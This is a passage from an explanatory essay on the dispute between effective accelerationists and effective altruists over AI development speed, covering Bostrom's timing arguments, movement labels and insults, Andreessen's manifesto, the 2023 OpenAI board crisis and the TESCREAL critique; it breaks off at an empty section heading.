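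In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that researchers would make rapid progress on safety once they had a real AGI to test. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AGI exists and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Accelerationists would like the speed and safety advocates would like the pause, although many safety advocates would doubt that companies racing one another would pause.

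Bostrom also gives accelerationists some practical arguments. A pause might drive AI development into military programs or less careful countries. Chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden jump when it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. On the other hand, if a treatment for aging seemed likely to arrive without AGI, it could make sense to delay AGI for decades, because most people would still live to see it.

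Jack Clark (2026) summarized Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", but Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. In a note to the online version, he adds that he had also planned to analyze the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left this for later because the paper was already long.

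### What decides between speed and caution

Bostrom's advice in 2026 sounds very different from his advice in 2003, mainly because he was counting different people. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, as he had already written in 2003 that people with a person-affecting view should put more weight on speed because they would want the living to survive long enough to benefit.

If a one-year pause reduced the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a longtermist who used Bostrom's billion years would accept it, since the benefit would be about a million times the loss from the delay. Someone who cared only about the living and thought AI would immediately end all deaths from other causes would refuse, because 60 million people would die during the pause and the lower risk would save 8 million on average.

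The probability of catastrophe matters because it limits how much good a pause can do. A pause cannot reduce a 0.5 percent risk by 0.75 percentage points. Verdon's "near zero" would therefore be a good reason for speed if only people alive today counted. But he also wanted to hurry for the sake of future humans, and if they count, "near zero" has to mean something like one in a billion to justify speed. He has given no argument for a number that small.

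But a high probability isn't enough to justify waiting, as the first row of Bostrom's table shows. No matter whose lives count, people also need to know how much a delay would change the risk. Safety advocates think it would give researchers time to learn how to control AI. Verdon thinks it would leave humanity weak, and told Fridman that people should become "formidable" as soon as possible in case a hostile AI or aliens appeared. If delay makes extinction more likely, longtermists should want to hurry too. The effect of delay on risk seems to be the most important input, and there is very little evidence about it because nobody has ever paused the development of AGI.

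The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Valuing energy instead of well-being doesn't affect the case for caution if the catastrophe ends growth forever, because the value of each year cancels out of the formula. But if AI killed everyone and then kept growing, someone who cared only about energy would not count this as a catastrophe. Torres quotes Verdon as saying that e/acc wants to minimize existential risk "to life itself, as a whole", and for him "life" could include machines. On a literal reading, many of the scenarios that frighten AI safety researchers might not be existential catastrophes.

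### Objections to the whole calculation

Some people think this kind of arithmetic is the wrong way to decide. Bostrom's surgery comparison, for example, leaves out consent. A patient with heart disease can choose whether to have an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence makes that choice for everyone, including people who would rather live another 40 years and then die. Even if the launch raised their life expectancy, it might still be wrong to go ahead without asking them.

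People also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. Parents want their children to outlive them, and many people would be horrified to learn that nobody would be left after they died, even if they lost only a few years of their own lives. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and thinks it may roughly cancel out, since people love their parents as well as their children. But this doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which someone can have without believing that potential people have a right to exist.

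If a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk justifies a year's delay, as the longtermist calculation implies, then almost any vague worry could justify delaying almost anything, and nobody can measure a change in risk that small. Accelerationists are right to distrust a method that could justify waiting for millions of years.

Critics who study the present harms of AI may reject both versions. Torres mentions worker exploitation, biased algorithms, disinformation and environmental damage. People can suffer these harms whether superintelligence arrives early or late, and both sides leave them out when they weigh only extinction against delay.

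Andreessen's word "murder" is open to a different objection. If allowing a preventable death is murder, then so is taking an expensive holiday, since the same money could save a child's life by buying bednets. Many effective altruists think rich people act wrongly when they let distant strangers die, though they rarely call it murder. Andreessen was applying a harsher version of their principle to people who want to slow AI down. Fortune also asked about the lives AI might end, which Andreessen's sentence leaves out, and 404 Media thought he was arguing against a straw man.

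### Verdon's case against forecasting

Verdon rejects the calculation for another reason. He thinks nobody can supply the probabilities. He told Fridman that an honest estimate of p(doom) would have to cover every possible future, but people mostly imagine the frightening ones because evolution favored ancestors who watched for danger. He added that anyone who could predict the future that well would be rich from trading stocks.

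He also appealed to chaos, the tendency of small uncertainties to grow exponentially in complicated systems. If an error of one millimeter doubles every day, for instance, it exceeds 1,000 kilometers after 30 days. Verdon had been in the room at Google during simulations for a quantum computing experiment in which, he said, even the biggest supercomputer couldn't estimate the probabilities of certain outcomes. He thought accurate estimates were also impossible for civilization, because it was too chaotic.

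Chaos is a reason to doubt precise estimates, such as a p(doom) of 17 percent, but it doesn't rule out every useful forecast. No meteorologist can say whether it will rain in Chicago on a particular day next July, but anyone can say that July will probably be warmer than January. Uncertainty also doesn't favor speed, because if nobody can estimate the chance that AI will kill people, it is hard to see how Andreessen can know that slowing it down will kill people.

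Verdon had asked others to be humble about the future, but he made an exception for forecasts that he thought followed from physics. He told Fridman that under the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically", and that people should therefore accelerate. This very ambitious prediction depends on the same doubtful thermodynamics as the rest of his theory.

He also considers pessimism dangerous. He calls it "hyperstitious", meaning that people make a bad future more likely by believing in it. This is sometimes true, since depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. But a warning can also help people prevent a disaster. If engineers say that a bridge is about to collapse, the city can close and repair it.

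### How far the reversal goes

Verdon told Fridman that if people never built advanced AI, they would leave "all the potential upside on the table". A longtermist could say almost the same about extinction. Both start from an enormous possible future and condemn whatever might prevent it, but Verdon sees delay, rather than extinction, as the main danger.

Verdon reproduces only the first half of Bostrom's 2003 argument. Bostrom compared the losses from delay with the losses from extinction, while Verdon dismissed the probabilities needed for that comparison. The July 2022 notes don't mention Bostrom or otherwise indicate that the founders got the idea from him.

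Andreessen's remark about murder is closer to a verbal inversion. AI safety advocates had warned that AI could kill people, and he answered that slowing it down would kill people. He could have made the inversion structural by comparing deaths from AI with deaths from delay, but he had already concluded that AI would cause none.

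## How insults and labels made two public camps

E/acc's founders wrote of "AGI alarmists" in July 2022, and by early 2023 they were also talking about "decels", "doomers" and "hall monitors". Some of their supporters soon began putting "e/acc" after their own names. Marc Andreessen added "murder" to this vocabulary in October 2023. These words were much quicker to pick up than the arguments about thermodynamics and the harm of delay.

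### Decels, doomers and hall monitors

In American schools, a hall monitor is a pupil who checks whether other pupils have permission to be in the corridor. Beff Jezos complained of a "hallmonitor complex" in the 2023 Twitter Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, and the comparison suggests that AI safety advocates enjoy enforcing rules. "Doomer" suggests that they are gloomy by temperament. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist", but it also sounds like "incel", a word for resentful men who can't find a partner. (Jezos said "doomercel" too, so the echo may be deliberate.)

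Jezos connected these insults by arguing that people can control a technology only while it changes slowly. He concluded that slowing it down and seeking control are "the same goal". This argument is hard to answer because it treats every request for caution as evidence of a hidden motive. If a researcher asks for a pause to test a model, an accelerationist can reply that a pause would give testers like her more power.

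Other speakers gave more personal explanations for their opponents' views. Bayeslord traced EA to Protestant guilt. Andreessen brought up "slave morality", Nietzsche's term for a morality that the weak adopt out of resentment of the strong. Amjad thought rationalists lacked discipline in their own lives and therefore wanted a world government to act as "a daddy in control". He also asked whether anyone could name a rationalist who had made something useful, and bayeslord suggested Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

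None of this affects whether advanced AI is dangerous. People who worry too much or enjoy telling others what to do can still be right about a risk.

The insults also hide large differences between the people they describe. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and wants companies to publish their safety tests, while another puts it at 90 percent and wants a worldwide ban. The label "doomer" covers both. "Decel" covers someone who wants more nuclear power, faster drug approvals and a pause on only the largest AI models, even though she wants most technology to speed up.

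Molly White writes in Citation Needed that accelerationists use "doomers" and "decels" to dismiss people. Mike Brock, a former technology executive, goes further in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, arguing that calling critics "decels" makes asking questions "morally suspect" as well as mistaken. That seems right, but Brock repeatedly calls e/acc fascist in the same essay, and readers who accept that word will have just as little reason to listen to an accelerationist.

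In private, the two groups got along better than the insults suggest. When Andreessen asked what might turn the dispute violent, Jezos answered that accelerationists and effective altruists went to the same parties and had interesting conversations. Andreessen, who had not opened physical mail since the anti-technology terrorist Ted Kaczynski's bombing campaign, was more worried. He argued that people who literally believed the world was ending would do anything. Bayeslord agreed that the ideologies were similar, and he later disavowed all violence in e/acc's name. Andreessen ignores EA's strong norm against "ends justify the means" reasoning, though a frightened person might still break it.

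### A badge that was easy to wear

During 2023, people in the technology industry began adding "e/acc" to their Twitter display names. Mother Jones (2024) names Garry Tan of Y Combinator and Martin Shkreli, the drug executive notorious for raising prices. *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) reports that several dozen prominent Silicon Valley figures had begun to align themselves with the movement by December.

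It is hard to tell how many people who used the e/acc label believed in it. Mother Jones points out that they could use it to show potential bosses and investors that they were "vaguely transgressive" and in the know. Tan ran the best-known start-up incubator and Andreessen one of the largest venture capital firms, so founders looking for money had a reason to use the label whether or not they had read the July 2022 notes. Effective altruists who pledge a tenth of their income give much stronger evidence of conviction, because the pledge is expensive.

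The founders' vagueness let people with different aims adopt the label. In an informal Twitter poll that The New Atlantis describes, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right, and the magazine found the movement clearer about its enemies than about its aims. Vagueness also reduced what bayeslord called the movement's "attack surface area", a computer security term for the places where an attacker might get in. "Build" is too vague for a critic to refute, unlike a detailed plan for AI policy.

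Leaving its views partly unexplained hurt the movement, because outsiders could assume whatever frightened them most. In a Twitter Space in March 2023, the musician Grimes warned the founders that they were "freaking people out" and driving people at nonprofits to "agitate for government regulation." If she was right, the group's style was helping to bring about the regulation it opposed.

### Optimism as a weapon

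Jezos called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon". A meme here is any idea that spreads when people copy it, so he was comparing pessimism about AI to a contagion and e/acc to a rival one. On Twitter he also described e/acc as "a memetic optimism virus", "a meta-religion" and "not a cult".

Jezos thought that engineers' mood affects how much they build. The New Atlantis quotes him as saying that many people working on powerful technology had come to hate themselves because "the whole system tells them that they are bad." He wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were heroes. The opposite of these heroes was the "wagie", someone who collects a salary at a big company without caring what it makes. An unhappy engineer at Google could therefore go from wagie to hero by quitting and starting a company, as Jezos had done.

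This is a reasonable way to encourage people, but it doesn't show whether their work is safe, because a cheerful or frightening message can spread well and still be false. The founders seem to have judged messages partly by how well they spread. Amjad complained that "AGI kills everyone" was a very catchy idea and that e/acc, which he thought "still kind of a nerdy thing", had nothing as catchy. His example was an incident at his company, Replit. When its AI couldn't debug a user's program, it asked the user for a screenshot, and several magazines turned this into a story about a machine getting out of control.

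Bayeslord agreed about the gap but thought ChatGPT might fill it without a slogan. People would find the chatbot useful for small tasks and grow attached to it, and it would never look like a robot with red eyes.

The positivity also depended heavily on having enemies. Much of the conversation was about decels, communists and bureaucrats, and Jezos described his optimism as a weapon against the "decel psyop", a supposed campaign of psychological manipulation. Andreessen later brought the same mixture of hope and accusation to a much larger audience.

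### A creed with enemies

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Andreessen published on 16 October 2023, is about 5,000 words long and consists mostly of short declarations. The political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "We believe" and compared the manifesto to the Nicene Creed, a Christian statement of faith. The form suits a movement seeking members, since readers can adopt a list of beliefs without following an argument that connects them. Andreessen ends by listing 56 "patron saints", including Jezos, Nick Land and John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel.

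Andreessen also adapted a sentence from the Futurist manifesto of 1909, in which the Italian poet Filippo Marinetti wrote that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces. Andreessen replaced poetry with technology, the same kind of verbal inversion that produced e/acc's name. Marinetti later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, and critics have emphasized the borrowing, but one adapted sentence is weak evidence about anyone's politics.

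Andreessen's manifesto opens with "We are being lied to", so readers learn that there are liars before they learn what the lies are. Fortune found that both this essay and his earlier one, "Why AI Will Save the World", were largely about bashing his opponents.

Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes the next passage, where he describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life and lists twelve of its names. The first is "existential risk." The others include sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle, tech ethics, risk management, and "trust and safety" (the usual name for teams that deal with abuse on online platforms).

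Andreessen doesn't list effective altruism, but he puts existential risk first, which makes EA's main worry about AI the leading example of a much larger enemy. The people behind these twelve names have never formed a camp. Many tech ethicists think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Some longtermists fear stagnation, as Andreessen does, and a bank's risk managers are mostly trying to protect its money. Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in its current sense only in 2002, so nobody could have used the term to demoralize people during most of those six decades.

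It is also difficult to treat the enemies as only ideas, because if slowing AI down is a form of murder, some people must be guilty of it.

Some readers liked most of Andreessen's creed but still objected to it. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of its roughly 108 statements but rejected its accelerationism where AI might threaten human existence. Ezra Klein of the New York Times, a prominent advocate of building more, thought its contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth. In a column quoted by Fortune, he called this outlook "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice". Silver and Klein both wanted a lot of new technology, and neither fits Andreessen's picture of the enemy.

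### Measuring how one-sided the manifesto is

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) compares the manifesto with other texts by powerful people in AI. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 leading executives and investors, collected 32 texts, and chose two by each of the seven people who had written most substantially on the subject: Andreessen, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025.

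Pérez-Urbina coded them sentence by sentence. Twelve codes mark expressions of the doctrine, such as the claim that technology will bring about a utopia, and matching codes mark sentences that contradict it. Ten more describe how an author responds to a worry about AI, for example by admitting a risk, refuting the worry or dismissing it as fear-mongering. The more forceful codes count double, and all counts are per 1,000 words. This gives each text one total for the doctrine (PRO) and one against it (ANTI), and two scores:

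adherence = PRO − ANTI

balance = smaller of PRO and ANTI / (PRO + ANTI)

A text with 12 points for the doctrine and 4 against has an adherence of 8 and a balance of 0.25. A text with 8 points for and none against has the same adherence, but its balance is 0, the most one-sided score possible, while a perfectly balanced text scores 0.5.

Both of Andreessen's texts were extremely one-sided in their support. In the other 13 texts, the author admitted at least one risk, usually before offering reassurance, but Andreessen acknowledged no concerns in his manifesto. The manifesto also contained more dismissive language than any other text.

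These scores depend on many judgments. Pérez-Urbina, the paper's only author, describes it as written against the doctrine and warns that the scores do not objectively measure what anyone believes. The method may also exaggerate a manifesto's adherence to the doctrine, because shorter sentences raise the count. If half of all sentences receive a code, 1,000 words will contain 50 coded sentences when each sentence has ten words, but only 20 when each has 25. But sentence length doesn't explain why Andreessen never admitted a risk, which is the best evidence that the manifesto is unusually one-sided.

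The rest of the results don't divide neatly into two camps. A 2023 speech on safety by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was almost as lopsided in the other direction. Yet Pérez-Urbina cites Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as an example of "benign techno-optimism", which combines high hopes for AI with serious attention to risks and remedies other than more technology. Khosla was close to neutral in 2017 and strongly one-sided by 2024. Five of the seven authors became more favorable to the doctrine over time.

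### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, a month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive, but he was back within five days. Mother Jones reported a rumor that the split between e/acc and EA had played a part. It also said that both accelerationists and doomers were speculating that the board had found Altman not committed enough to safety. In The Economist that December, Farrell compared the rift in AI to a religious schism.

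The story had some basis. Two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA organizations. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, were not known as effective altruists. Sutskever soon said he regretted his part and joined the employees calling for Altman's return.

Altman fit the role of accelerationist even less well. In May 2023 he had signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", and he had told the Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent harm. Baker-White says of him only that he jokingly sparred with Jezos on Twitter. In the 2023 Twitter Space, Jezos had attacked OpenAI for designing AI from the top down and predicted that it would lose users much as Netflix had, by raising prices or letting quality slip.

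The board said it fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. According to a summary of a law firm's review that OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published that summary after Altman had won, so it isn't neutral evidence. Toner later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, among other things.

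Safety may therefore have mattered to some directors. But a board can distrust its chief executive without having a view on how fast civilization should grow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave if Altman did not return, and they had reasons unrelated to e/acc, including loyalty, their jobs and a planned sale of their shares. Describing the crisis as a battle between two philosophies made it easier to follow, but it attributed to most participants beliefs they had never expressed.

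### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon on 1 December 2023, two weeks after the OpenAI crisis began. A forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and found that the voices matched. The New Atlantis says Forbes named Verdon against his will, and some of his supporters called it doxing, or publishing someone's private identity. Forbes replied that his identity was a matter of public interest.

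Both sides had a point about Verdon's anonymity. He had started using a pseudonym so that he could complain about big technology companies while working for one, which is a good reason to be anonymous. But by late 2023 he was influencing investors and running Extropic, an AI hardware start-up. Readers who saw him urging faster AI development could reasonably want to know about his business interest in it.

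Verdon told Forbes, in a passage Studio Dirt quotes, that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that his persona was so intense because intensity is "what gets algorithmically amplified". The angriest version of his views got the most attention on social media, so the public saw more of his insults than of the parties he went to with effective altruists. After he lost his anonymity, he began giving long interviews under his own name, in which he was noticeably milder.

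### Attempts to leave the pair

Some people wanted fast progress in most fields and caution about a few, and neither label suited them. Vitalik Buterin offered d/acc as an alternative. Keeping the suffix let him present himself as someone who wanted more technology, while the "d" let him say which technologies should come first. The name may have made accelerationists more willing to listen to his caution, but it also kept the discussion on e/acc's terms, since anyone who calls every position a kind of acceleration has accepted that speed is the main question.

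Writers at Harmless AI, a group newsletter, looked for a middle position between e/acc's enthusiasm and the fear of extinction, according to Mother Jones. Other movements already had their own names, such as "progress studies" and "abundance". They wanted more science, housing and clean energy, and had no particular quarrel with EA.

Bayeslord tried to change how people understood e/acc. In a statement that The New Atlantis quotes, he said he didn't want to see "a single tweet" claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment, which he called "reliability engineering" and considered valuable. The new name associated alignment less with extinction and more with ordinary engineering, such as making sure that a bridge stays up, which an accelerationist could support without embarrassment. This was a real concession, and people who see e/acc as simply opposed to safety tend to overlook it. But while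 he accepted some of his opponents' work, he also gave them a new insult, saying he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose."

### The labels in 2025 and 2026

Government officials at first treated e/acc as the dangerous one of the two movements. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary under Joe Biden, warned a defense conference against "effective acceleration", saying that breaking things is too risky with AI. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the entrepreneur Mark Pincus invoked effective accelerationism approvingly, and other technology executives looked forward to lighter regulation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety.

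People seem to have used the name "e/acc" less over time. *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* (2026), a post on LessWrong, describes the movement as mostly dead, with hardly any mention of it on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. This is one observer's impression, without a count of mentions, on a forum where e/acc was never popular. It is still plausible, because supporters would find it hard to keep feeling like rebels when the vice president agrees with them, and the post treats rebellion as e/acc's central idea.

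Some of the vocabulary stayed in use after the badge fell out of use. A 404 Media headline called Trump a "decel president", which shows that people could now use the insult without any connection to AI safety. Writers who criticize or explain the movement were still using "e/acc" in 2026. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) under the heading "Perennial" and described it in terms of growth, progress and abundance.

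Verdon has kept the name. In a 2026 interview, Hsu introduced him as the founder of e/acc and billed him as "Beff Jezos", with his real name in parentheses, more than two years after Forbes had published it. The interview's chapter titles include "Accelerate or Die", "Doomers Power Centralization" and "Debating Doom Narratives", which suggest that he was still discussing much the same subjects as in 2023.

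"Effective altruism" also became an accusation in national politics. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 15 September that leading voices in the Trump administration had made EA a target that week. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an official effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Amjad had wished in 2023 for a catchier reply to fears about AI, and the government was now producing its own memes. There is no sign that e/acc's founders were involved.

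The meaning of "EA" narrowed over time. In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord objected only to the "anti-AGI factions of EA", which implied that the movement had other factions. By September 2026, the summary of Gold's article described effective altruists simply as people who focus on reducing harm from AI. That description left out the other causes, such as global health, that had once received most of the movement's money.

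Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics saw the attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The critics are right that a small movement can't account for that concern. As early as November 2023, more than 70 percent of Americans in an Ipsos survey, Republicans as well as Democrats, wanted standards for testing AI safety. Effective altruists have funded and organized a lot of AI safety work, but they can have been only a very small share of those Americans.

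Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that Trump's allies were also trying to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". "Doomer" was now an insult for a man who was developing AI about as fast as anyone. Amodei has often warned about AI's dangers, but he also runs a company that builds some of the most powerful models in the world, and he wrote the hopeful essay that Pérez-Urbina singled out.

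People close to EA had begun to distance themselves from the name before this. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, told Wired in March 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, although her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy. She may have been sincere, since someone can share friends and concerns with a movement without belonging to it. The movement's own organizations still use the name, and *Effective altruism in depth* still uses bednets and factory farms as examples to explain it. EA has no membership list, so a person accused of being an effective altruist can't prove otherwise, and an accuser can treat any denial as concealment.

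## The argument that the two movements share one ideology

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who came to see longtermism as harmful, thinks accelerationists and "doomers" are ideologically related. Torres was making a similar argument before most people had heard of e/acc. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, from June 2023, traced AI's boosters and its doomers to "common origins" in a bundle of futurist ideologies. That December, after the OpenAI crisis, Torres applied the argument to e/acc in detail.

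### What TESCREAL stands for

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call this bundle of ideologies TESCREAL. The T is for transhumanism, the enhancement of people with technology. The E is for Extropianism, the first organized transhumanist movement, which was strongly libertarian and ran a mailing list in the 1990s. The S is for singularitarianism, the expectation that AI will set off changes so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after them. The C is for cosmism, the hope that people and their machines will spread through space and redesign it, including its galaxies. The remaining letters stand for the rationalists of LessWrong (R), effective altruism (EA) and longtermism (L).

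Gebru and Torres claim that these ideologies grew out of one another and that many of the same people contributed to several of them. In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Torres compared them to a single "wriggling organism" about 30 years old. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that this tradition drives the race to build AGI and descends from 20th-century eugenics. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

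The charge about eugenics is separate from the question of whether EA and e/acc share an ideology, because two quite different movements could both have roots in eugenics.

E/acc has no letter in the acronym TESCREAL. Torres thinks neither e/acc nor "doomer" needs one, because both are variants of what the acronym already covers.

### Torres's argument

With its steps numbered, the argument that Torres made in Truthdig is:

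1. Both movements want to maximize something.
2. Both want a vast civilization that spreads through space and is at least partly non-biological.
3. Both speak of effectiveness, altruism, existential risk and the light of consciousness.
4. Both descend from transhumanism and Extropianism.
5. They differ mainly about how dangerous AGI is and whether governments should regulate it.

Torres concludes that the two movements are having a "family dispute". On a five-foot map of ideologies, Torres writes, they would be "about an inch apart", while AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, would be about three feet from both.

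Torres also concedes that "longtermism" would be a more accurate name than "EA" for e/acc's opponents, because EA is broad and some effective altruists think longtermism "is nuts", as Torres put it on the podcast. This narrows the comparison to accelerationists and longtermists, so it doesn't apply to someone who buys bednets and has no opinion about AGI.

Torres adds that most of EA's leaders and grant-makers have moved toward longtermism. Open Philanthropy gave much more money to global health than to AI in 2017, but those figures are too old to show how far the movement had shifted by the end of 2023. Even if all of EA's leaders and grant-makers had become longtermists, that would not mean every donor had.

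### Two things to maximize

Wanting to maximize something is very common. A company may try to maximize its profits and a missionary the number of people he converts, but nobody would say they share an ideology for this reason. Torres widened the category further on Tech Won't Save Us, observing that utilitarianism and capitalism arose at around the same time and doubting that this was a coincidence, since both are about maximization. By that standard, most of the business world would be ideologically related to e/acc.

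A more important difference, which Torres grants, is that accelerationists want more energy use while longtermists want more moral value. Torres suggests that this may not matter much in practice, because using more energy might be the best way to produce what longtermists value. That might be true up to a point, but longtermists would see no value in energy use that made nobody better off.

### The same picture of the future

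Torres has much better evidence that prominent longtermists and accelerationists imagine a similar future. William MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that there is "a moral case for space settlement", and that if future people are well off enough, a civilization twice as large is "twice as good". Guillaume Verdon and his colleagues also want humanity to spread beyond the Earth and favor "pro-population growth policies".

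Toby Ord, a philosopher and leading longtermist who co-founded EA, even extended the Kardashev scale, accelerationists' favorite measure of progress. In an appendix to his book *The Precipice*, he added a fourth type of civilization, which would use all the energy in the accessible universe, or about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Sagan's formula gives this civilization a score of 4.06.

The founders of e/acc claimed one difference between the movements. They wrote in July 2022 that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology, "in contrast to transhumanism", and Verdon thought longtermists were too attached to humanity in its current form. Torres compares this claim with longtermist writing, which gives it little support. Ord writes that keeping people forever as they are today "may also squander our legacy". Nick Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself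 constitute an existential catastrophe". Verdon has also spoken warmly of a "transhumanist path forward" in which people augment themselves with machines.

But Torres goes further than these quotations by saying that the most prominent longtermists believe we *should* radically reengineer humanity. In the lines Torres quotes, Ord and Bostrom object to giving up the option forever. A young couple who haven't decided to have children might still be very upset to learn that they never could.

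Longtermists also attach conditions to this future. MacAskill's claim about its size is conditional, and Bostrom would consider the replacement of people by machines that aren't conscious an existential catastrophe. The founders of e/acc also thought that outcome would be terrible, but they told readers not to worry about it.

A longtermist doesn't have to want any of this either. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. If 10 billion people lived in each century of that time, the total would be 10¹⁷, roughly a million times as many as have ever lived. Someone could care enormously about those people and be content for them all to stay on Earth with ordinary human bodies.

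### Borrowed words

The resemblance between the two names can't tell us much, since a parody borrows words on purpose.

Verdon said "effective" meant finding the actions with "the highest impact on the expansion of the scope and scale of civilization". Truthdig compares this with the EA website's aim of finding where one more person "can have the greatest impact". Verdon's definition describes EA's way of choosing what to do, but with a different goal.

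His use of "altruism" is closer to a play on words, since the "emergent altruism" he expects from competition doesn't require anyone to be altruistic.

The founders' language about consciousness is harder to explain as a joke. On the day he named the movement, Swarthy made preserving "the light of consciousness" humanity's overarching goal, and Verdon and a colleague wrote that losing consciousness in the universe would be "the absolute worst outcome". Longtermists would mostly agree. Accelerationists may have picked up the phrase "the light of consciousness" from Elon Musk, who also uses it, without reading any longtermists. But Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", so the idea may have reached e/acc indirectly through him.

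"Existential risk" is the weakest example. Verdon says he wants to minimize it, which Torres counts as agreement with longtermists. Marc Andreessen put it first on his list of enemies, and Torres counts this as agreement too, because Andreessen is, in Torres's view, "no less worried" about such risks and merely thinks the decels are the bigger one. If both embracing and denouncing the term count as evidence that the movements are alike, it is hard to imagine what an accelerationist could have said about existential risk that would count as evidence of a difference.

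### Common ancestors

The AI safety movement does have roots in Extropianism. On the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky met people such as Ben Goertzel, who later popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" and founded modern cosmism. Yudkowsky later created LessWrong. With the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, he also started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference where Bostrom and Goertzel both spoke.

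Yudkowsky began as something close to an accelerationist. His institute, which dates from 2000, was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its stated mission was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". According to *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026), as a teenager he had called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". He later became the best-known advocate of stopping it. This change is probably the best single piece of evidence that the two movements are related, because he didn't have to give up his hopes for the far future to make it.

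EA as a whole has other origins. It began with work on global poverty, and one of its main inspirations was an essay the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in 1971, which argued that people have as much duty to save a distant child as a nearby one. That argument did not come from the Extropians, who included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* on their official reading list.

E/acc's origins are less certain. Verdon named his company Extropic and said that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism. Torres also compares Andreessen's remark about murder to the Extropians' "proactionary principle", under which people deciding about a new technology should count the harm of not developing it. But "extropy" is a play on "entropy", and Extropic designs computers based on thermodynamics, so Verdon, a physicist, could have chosen the name for its link to physics. The July 2022 notes credit Nick Land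 and several scientists but do not mention any Extropian.

At least one old Extropian recognized the resemblance. Giulio Prisco, who discovered the Extropian movement in the 1990s, wrote *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) for Turing Church shortly after *Forbes* identified Verdon. He says that e/acc gives him "similar vibes" and covers many of the same subjects as the Extropian mailing list did, such as nanotechnology, mind uploading and settling space. Torres quotes his guess that e/acc is "a new instance" of a spirit common to extropy, futurism and cosmism. But by "futurism" Prisco partly means the Italian futurists of the early 20th century, who are not in the TESCREAL acronym. He was describing a mood he enjoyed, and a similar mood doesn't prove that one movement came from the other.

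Proof that the two movements have a common intellectual origin would not show that they agree. Land and the left-wing accelerationists both drew on Deleuze and Guattari but came to opposite conclusions about capitalism.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that nearly everything Gebru and Torres say about TESCREAL echoes theological debates of the early and middle 20th century. Those debates concerned determinism and postmillennialism, the Christian belief that Christ will return after a golden age. If this is right, Torres could fairly answer that an argument isn't false just because theologians once made a similar one. Effective altruists can give the same answer when critics link their ideas to the Extropians.

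### How far apart an inch is

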